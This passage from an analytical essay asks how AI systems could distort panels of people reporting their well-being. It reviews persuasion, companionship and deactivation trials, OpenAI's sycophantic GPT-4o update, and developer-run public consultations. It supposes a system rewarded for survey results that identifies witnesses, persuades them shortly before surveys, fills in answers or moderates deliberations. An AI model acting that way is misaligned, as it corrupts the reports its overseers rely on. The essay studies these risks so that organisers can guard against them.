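| 1 | 50% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| 2 | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 4 | 44% | 50% | 46% | 44% |

The decline does not appear at all in the standing panel's results. The rotating panel's results are always two points too high, but they measure the decline correctly because the panel's mix of new and experienced members never changes.

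Witnesses who are used only once have little time to develop skill or trust. Hurlburt believes people describe their experience more reliably after practice, and Amaya and colleagues think they become more honest as trust grows. Organisers could give everyone a few practice signals and discard the answers, which would probably capture part of the benefit. Using each witness only once also prevents organisers from following one person through a divorce or an illness, and it requires much more recruiting.

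In return, it protects members' independence. Someone who has served for years may rely on the payments or feel loyal to the organisers, and the system has had longer to find out who she is. If each report has a 5% chance of revealing to the system that its sender is a witness, the chance that the system has identified her is about 10% after two reports and 92% after 50.

A third option is to keep a standing panel and ask a fresh group the same questions at the same time. If 60% of 1,000 standing members and 50% of 1,000 new people are content, the gap is well outside the margin of error of about four points. The cause could be conditioning, dropout or a system that has been winning over the standing members. Organisers would have to investigate to learn which, but any of these would be a reason not to rely on the standing panel.

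This check needs about 4,800 people in each group to detect a gap of only two points, and it will find no gap if the system has influenced everyone equally. The fresh group also costs nearly as much as a single-use panel of the same size, so organisers who can afford a fresh group might as well take their main results from it.

Single use therefore looks like the best default when the system has a stake in the answers. It also fits the earlier suggestion of signalling each person only twice, which leaves little time for conditioning. Researchers could also run a small standing panel to study how individual lives change, provided its reports do not count towards the system's score.

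## Experiments on how AI changes what people feel and report

Questioning a witness only once limits how much the questions can change her, but she may already have spent years talking to AI systems. The earlier example of prior influence assumed that a system had raised the share of contented people from 40% to 70%. If contentment follows a bell curve, everyone's contentment would have to rise by about 0.78 standard deviations. Randomised trials with present systems give some idea of how realistic this is. Effects were much easier to find in the trials that measured opinions than in those that measured how people felt.

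### Changing opinions in one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The chat partner was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and participants were not told which. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

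| Persuader | Extra shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited lay people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with whether people thought their partner had made things up.

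In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision.

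Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the shift remained after a month. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks after a conversation meant to make them more open to being wrong, and detected no decay. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect on moral judgements after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants and the result barely reached statistical significance.

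If opinions drift back like this, a system trying to sway a survey would have the most effect by talking to people shortly beforehand. If the survey date were random and unannounced, the system would have to keep trying to persuade people all year.

A chatbot can also influence later discussions between people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people talked to a chatbot before discussing a topic with other people. Participants tended to lose trust in chatbots that always disagreed with them, but these chatbots made them more likely to change their initial opinions in the later discussion. A member of a holdout group who joined such a discussion would hear opinions that a chatbot had already shaped.

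None of these experiments asked an AI to convince people that their own lives were going well. That may be harder than changing their minds about policy, because people know more about their own lives. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between an AI conversation's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes and the least effective for changing behaviour. Organisers could therefore compare people's reports with records of their behaviour. If people said they were sleeping much better but their sleep had not changed, one possible explanation would be that they had started talking about sleep differently.

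### Writing assistants and shared opinions

An AI can influence people without arguing with them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people in two experiments wrote about social issues, some with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey afterwards found that the attitudes of people who used the tool had moved towards its position.

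Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the AI's suggestions. That is an eighth of the scale, about as large as the immediate effect of a 14-minute debate with an AI. It also reports that most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own attitudes, and that warnings made little difference.

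*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this may happen. People who write with an AI assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and elaborate on the ideas it offers. This is a particular problem for testimony, which depends on memory. If a woman types "This afternoon was" and her phone suggests "busy but rewarding", she may check whether the phrase is acceptable instead of recalling the afternoon. *Reactive Writers* also cites studies in which positively biased suggestions affected the sentiment of what people wrote. Organisers should therefore switch off writing suggestions on any device used to collect testimony.

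An assistant that pulls everyone towards the same view also makes a survey look more precise. Suppose people's ratings average 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and an assistant moves everyone a fifth of the way towards 10. The average rises to 6 and the standard deviation falls to 1.6. For a random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error shrinks from 0.063 to 0.051, even though the average is one point away from what people would have said without the assistant.

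Other kinds of AI need not make opinions more alike. A chatbot that agrees with each user may make people's opinions diverge, and some research has found that a single conversation with one can make political views more extreme. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), small groups discussed controversial topics with the help of AI-suggested messages. How often a person used the suggestions was not significantly correlated with changes in the diversity of opinions around them. The paper concludes that AI help can keep people with different opinions in contact. Whether a population's views converge therefore depends on what the AI suggests and to whom.

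### Loneliness and well-being

In one of the larger trials of how chatbots affect people's feelings, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

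On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the longer use rather than resulted from it. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. That comparison is imperfect because the voice versions led people to talk for longer.

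In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or, as a control, played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. With 183 people split between two groups, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

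A larger trial found little lasting effect from making an AI friendlier. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship, from cold and formal to warm and personal. Immediately after a conversation, people with the warmer versions felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than those with the colder ones, but this difference shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ in emotional health, and the margin of error was only 0.05 standard deviations.

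Even a temporary lift of that size could distort experience sampling if a system chatted with people between the signal and their answer. The warmer versions also made people want more AI companionship. When the trial ended, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI.

A result from a three-week trial is more troubling for anyone who relies on testimony. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI (which agreed with them and supported their views), a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Yet the two groups spent about the same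 amount of time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI gave people a new standard of comparison, because it made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. A random panel would report the drop in satisfaction accurately, but it could not show whether human company had become worse or people now expected more from it. A system might exploit the same effect in reverse, by being such poor company that people felt more satisfied with their friends.

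Some results favour chatbots. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, loneliness fell slightly faster over the semester among students who used a well-being app than among those who didn't. Human company may work better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, though the human pairs had also met briefly in person.

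### Paying people to stay away

The trials above gave people an AI to use. Researchers can also measure a technology's prior influence by taking it away from people who already use it, as they have done to create holdout groups for social media.

*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* summarises an experiment in which 1,095 people in Denmark either gave up Facebook for a week or carried on as usual. Those who gave it up became more satisfied with their lives, especially if they had used it heavily. *A scoping review of social media in child, adolescents and young adults* describes a four-week version in which well-being rose slightly but loneliness did not change. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, people who left Facebook also scored higher on an index of life satisfaction and seven emotions.

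Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram on users' emotional state*, measured the effect in much larger groups before the 2020 US election. They paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who left for only one week.

*Taking a break* (Hanley, Watt and Coventry, 2019) surveyed 78 social media users before a one-week break and found that those who posted and interacted more were also more satisfied with their lives. This correlation did not come from random assignment, so it could make social media look beneficial even if happier people just post more.

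In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial on AI assistants. They recruited 625 US users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, mostly for practical tasks, and would accept $40 a week to stop. A browser extension blocked AI websites for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. Participants answered daily experience-sampling questions.

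| What people gave up | For how long | Comparison group | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6 weeks | 1 week off | Emotional state improved by 0.060 |
| Instagram | 6 weeks | 1 week off | Emotional state improved by 0.041 |
| AI assistants | 2 weeks | 1 day off | Loneliness fell by 0.10; no significant change in emotional state |

People who gave up AI for two weeks also saw more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Among the 442 people who answered again two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations.

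The evidence is fairly weak, however. The 95% confidence interval for the main result, calculated from the reported significance level, is about 0.01 to 0.19. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, possibly because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results after adjusting for the difference in completion rates. Participants also knew whether they were giving up AI, so some may have reported the benefits they expected.

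All these trials measure what happens when one person leaves and nearly everybody else stays. They cannot show what life would be like if nobody used the technology. Suppose a platform lowers each user's well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, and lowers everyone's by another 0.2 by causing local clubs to close. Someone who leaves regains only the 0.06, because the clubs stay closed, so the trial would find less than a quarter of the total effect.

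The error can also go the other way. A person who gives up AI gets help from friends who still have time to give it. If everyone gave it up, those friends would have extra work of their own and more people asking them for help. But people might enjoy being asked. A trial in which only a few hundred people give up AI cannot determine which effect would be larger.

A two-week break from AI also cannot undo its earlier influence. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, which suggests that long use matters. The people who depend most on AI may also have refused to stop for $40 a week. Still, Zhao and colleagues point out that the effects of introducing AI to new users will become harder to study as people who have never used it become rare, so researchers may increasingly need to pay users to stop.

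### Answers that people did not write

An AI can also alter a report after the person has had the feeling, by drafting the answer or replacing the respondent. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of surveyed participants from an online research platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. That figure includes people who used AI only occasionally, so it is not the share of answers that AI wrote. The researchers also compared answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed with AI-generated ones, and found the AI-generated answers more alike and more positive.

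*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were significantly more likely to use AI than those elsewhere. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) found 49 responses with signs of AI authorship in two surveys run on Prolific. That count may include some responses written by people and miss some written by AI.

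These figures come mostly from people who answer surveys for money and have a reason to finish quickly. A panel drawn from a population register might do better. *A Penny for Your Prompts* notes that people who answer political or product surveys may see their opinions make a difference, a benefit that participants in scientific surveys don't get. Witnesses whose reports guide a powerful system would have more reason to write their own answers, though some might ask an AI how to make their case more persuasive.

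*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily catch simple AI-written answers but perform much worse when software imitates an entire respondent. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) also found limits to automated detection and recommends manual inspection. In the experiments for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, AI agents that browse the web often disclosed that they were AI and refused to answer surveys meant for humans. Organisers cannot rely on this behaviour if the system filling in the survey benefits from the result.

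Text detectors can't tell whether a person or software chose a number on a slider. If half the population is content, but software supplies 10% of the answers and always reports contentment, the survey will show 55% content. Organisers could send human interviewers to a random tenth of the panel and compare the results with answers collected by phone, although the two may also differ because people present themselves differently to a visitor.

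Observers who report for people unable to describe their own feelings also need protection from AI influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. When a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. A visiting observer should therefore record how an infant or a person with advanced dementia seems to feel before seeing any AI's assessment.

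### What these sizes mean for a panel drawn today

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the effect on loneliness was 0.1 standard deviations. A shift of that size in everyone's contentment would move the share of contented people from 50% to 54%. That four-point change is far smaller than the 30 points in the earlier example, but well above the margin of error of about one point for a random sample of 10,000 people. The earlier holdout comparison, with 500 people in each group, has a margin of about six points, so it would probably not detect the change. Organisers would need about 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

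The effect on a worldwide panel would be smaller still. If the billion or so people who use standalone AI each month had shifted by four points and nobody else had shifted, the world average would move by half a point. Nonresponse looks like a more urgent problem, since the two largest vaccination surveys were off by 14 and 17 points. AI-written answers could also distort the results more than AI's prior influence on panel members if organisers recruited the panel online. This ranking covers only measured effects, and two weeks without AI may reveal only part of the effects of years of use.

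A far more capable system might not have a proportionally larger effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation when restricted and 37 when unrestricted, and its effect was about four points larger when unrestricted. If every tripling adds four points, the next four would take more than 110 claims, which few people could absorb in 14 minutes. Kirk and colleagues found that a moderately warm AI was more appealing than an extremely warm one, and that letting it remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. People may also become more suspicious of AI, although studies so far have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

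There are equally good reasons to expect larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the lasting effect of short conversations, but many people talk to AI every day. If each conversation added a lasting 1.9 points, ten would add 19. If each only renewed the same effect, the shift would stay near 13 points, however often people talked. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

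The well-being trials also used systems that were not aimed at changing people's survey answers. A system rewarded for those answers could test different approaches on millions of people and keep whichever raised the scores most. It could also influence their jobs, friendships and medical care, which no chatbot in these trials controlled.

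## Cases in which AI developers asked the public

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on whether users approved of its answers. This version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Developers have also consulted the public more carefully, using outside firms to recruit about a thousand people to say how AI should behave. These consultations come closer to random sampling, but the developer still makes many of the choices.

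### Ratings from people who already use the product

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The ratings come only from people who choose to click, so they leave out users who never do, people who have given up on ChatGPT and people who never tried it. If dissatisfied users leave, approval rises although nobody has changed their mind, just as dropout raised contentment on the standing panel.

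OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings became part of an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT was using. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with a mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model then becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the ratings and also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

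OpenAI's tests before it released the update mostly looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares how different users react to different versions, the few people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

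The case is good evidence that user ratings can push a model towards flattery, but it doesn't show how strongly, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It also doesn't show whether the problem was who gave the ratings or what the ratings measured, though the A/B test suggests that what they measured was at least part of it. If OpenAI picked the test users at random, as companies usually do, then even a random sample of users preferred the flattering version. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone at the time, but it doesn't show whether the answer helped them over the following month. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

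Training adapted the model's answers to please whoever was rating them. Neither OpenAI nor the model sought out users who enjoy flattery, so this is not a case of an AI choosing whose reports count. It is closer to Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob than to the system that questions 1,000 contented people.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an extra testing phase that would give it more feedback from users who opt in, and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback".

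### Who takes part in consultations

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that gathers public input on AI, asked Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot.

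For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults through the survey company PureSpectrum. The group matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a finding that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. If a similar share passed their filter, it excluded about four in ten adults, including people whom AI may affect without their knowing much about it.

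Meta has held several "community forums" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, discuss the subject with one another and with experts, and then answer the survey again. Democracy Technologies, a website about digital participation, describes the method as starting with a random, representative sample of the population. Meta's October 2023 forum instead started with people who had signed up to take surveys for the polling firm YouGov, as Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Meta chose the forum's four countries: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

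YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group that would answer the surveys without joining the discussions. 1,545 people took part, or about 9% of those interviewed. If everyone who was interested had been invited and had accepted at the same rate, about 13% would have taken part. Both percentages exclude people who ignored YouGov's survey or had never joined its panel.

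YouGov also weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues say the results therefore apply to each country's general population. That would be true only if people who wanted to spend a weekend discussing chatbots held much the same views as people of the same age and education who didn't. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, about 60% of participants had already used it or something similar, so they may have been unusually interested in AI. The control group cannot correct for this, because everyone in it had also expressed interest in taking part.

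The table compares five consultations. CIP runs the Global Dialogues itself, without a developer in charge.

| Consultation | People | Who could take part | What it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 | US adults familiar with generative AI, reached through PureSpectrum | Principles for a chatbot |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | Members of YouGov's opt-in panels in four countries | 38 policy proposals |
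| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 | People in 19 countries who could read English | Which of four chatbot answers was best |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 | People in the United States and India | Uses of AI agents and limits on them |
| CIP's Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 6,000 in seven rounds | People recruited through Prolific in about 70 countries | Use of AI, trust and daily life |

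Prolific, which recruits research participants online, supplies 1,000 people every two months for the Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project calls them a stratified representative sample. If they were spread evenly over 70 countries, there would be about 14 people per country, and people without internet access cannot take part. AI may also have written some of the answers, as it seems to have done in other surveys on Prolific.

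Consultations run by organisations other than AI developers can also fail to explain how participants were selected. In October 2025, Stanford organised a deliberative poll about a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives the size of the control groups, but not the selection method.

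### Opinions and experiences

Most of these consultations asked for opinions about how AI should behave, and the organisers decided much of what participants could respond to. In Anthropic's exercise, participants voted on statements and could add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant.

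To choose among those statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

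Multiplying the two figures protects a minority that is large enough to form its own group. Smaller minorities can still lose every vote, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Broad agreement is a reasonable test for a chatbot's rules, but it would be a bad test for testimony because it would discard reports of any experience that few people share.

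Meta's forums included a few questions about people's own lives. A Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab report (2026) on a forum about AI glasses and other wearable devices compares answers from ten national groups across three forums. It combines three questions about whether AI has a positive impact on a person's everyday life, work and personal life. After the discussions, the share who thought so was 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points higher in every group. Among the 319 Americans at the wearables forum in November 2025, it rose from 38.2% to 47.2%.

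A few days of discussion can hardly have changed what AI had already done for these people. Some may have tried a chatbot for the first time, since the share of Americans in the 2023 forum who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. But most of the increase probably came from people judging the same effects on their lives differently. Before the discussions, the share of Americans reporting a positive impact was lower in 2025 (38.2%) than in 2023 (49.8%), though both groups were volunteers and may have differed in other ways.

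AI also helped run the wearables forum. An AI-assisted platform managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet people to talk and moved the groups through the agenda. A separate chatbot answered questions about the briefing materials, and 56.5% of participants used it. Afterwards, 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. That doesn't prove it did, but an AI with a stake in the result should not moderate discussions among the people judging it.

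The Global Dialogues come closest to asking people to report their experiences. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers what people use AI for, whether they trust it and how it is changing their daily lives. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* concludes that an AI can reinforce false beliefs without saying anything false, just by always being agreeable. That fits the GPT-4o case. But people were describing the role of AI in their lives, usually from memory, and none of these projects asked people at random moments what they were experiencing.

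### What developers did with the answers

Anthropic trained one experimental model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics. This suggests that public input doesn't have to make a model less capable, but running the experiment did not commit Anthropic to using the public's principles in its products.

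OpenAI went further in 2025 and used public input to revise its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company describes the process:

1. OpenAI selected prompts for which the best answer might be a matter of opinion.
2. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the choice.
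3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.
4. Where they disagreed, OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would fit their views better. A researcher proposed some and AI models proposed others.
5. Internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure depends on which prompts OpenAI selected and on how its own model interpreted the Spec. AI also helped interpret people's answers. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the AI method missed.

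OpenAI acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It says the English requirement and other criteria biased the sample, that automated steps may reduce the legitimacy of the process, and that it did not check the final proposals with participants. It also published the data, as CIP does for the Global Dialogues, so outsiders can test whether other conclusions fit the answers better. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

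The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks, but wanted safeguards such as a final say before an agent acts in medical or financial matters. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the organisers say they hope to provide "durable steers" for the technology. Meta, in its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. Neither page commits the companies to following the results.

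### Arguments over sortition for AI

Advocates of sortition want a more independent process. DemocracyNext argues that decisions about AI are political as well as technical, so company owners, experts and politicians should not make them alone. Lotteries would also rotate responsibility among ordinary people. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists five options for global public deliberation on AI, including an independent international assembly chosen by lot.

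In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) propose a global assembly to draft a bill of rights and local assemblies to write specific policies. They argue that recommendations from randomly selected people follow the wider public's preferences more closely and are more likely to be accepted. Their examples include the Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion, which led to successful referendums.

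Randomly chosen people may not understand AI well enough, and results from Meta's wearables forum give this objection some support. The share of participants who could define a hallucination (a false statement that a language model presents as fact) rose from 38.4% before the forum to 55% after it, but the share who could say what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13.4%. How much this matters depends on the question. People can decide whether they want a stranger's glasses to record them without knowing how the software was trained, but they would need more technical knowledge to judge whether a safety test is adequate.

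Legitimacy is a harder problem. Nobody elects the members of an assembly, and those who take part may differ from those who decline. If a developer also chooses the questions and decides which answers to adopt, a consultation can make the developer's decisions look more democratic than they are. Landemore and colleagues propose that the United Nations commission the assemblies, which would help. But they would also include leaders in AI among those who design and govern the process, which could give developers back some of the control that a lottery is meant to remove. The article discloses that Landemore advised an OpenAI programme on democratic input.

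It also matters whether anyone has to act on the result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that oversight of AI exists in principle but that "usable leverage remains limited". Making the result binding would give a few hundred unelected people a lot of power. Ireland avoided this by putting the proposals to all voters, but the company consultations had no equivalent vote.

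These objections apply differently to testimony, which requires no technical knowledge and contains no instructions for a developer. A developer could still be bound to let others collect such reports, publish all the results, including bad ones, and explain publicly how it will respond.

### The distance from an independent draw

An outside recruiter stops a developer from picking individual participants, and control groups and open data make the results easier to check. But these recruiters mostly draw on people who have volunteered for surveys, and the developer may still choose the countries, exclude people who know little about AI or select the prompts. None of the consultations in the table is described as using a public random number to draw participants from a list of the whole population, which outsiders could verify.

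Some developers already leave more of the work to survey organisations. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe how Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is measuring awareness of AI, its use and attitudes towards it in more than 140 countries through the 2026 World Poll. A similar arrangement could work for testimony if the pollster published how it selects people and the developer could not cancel the survey or withhold its results when the findings were unfavourable.
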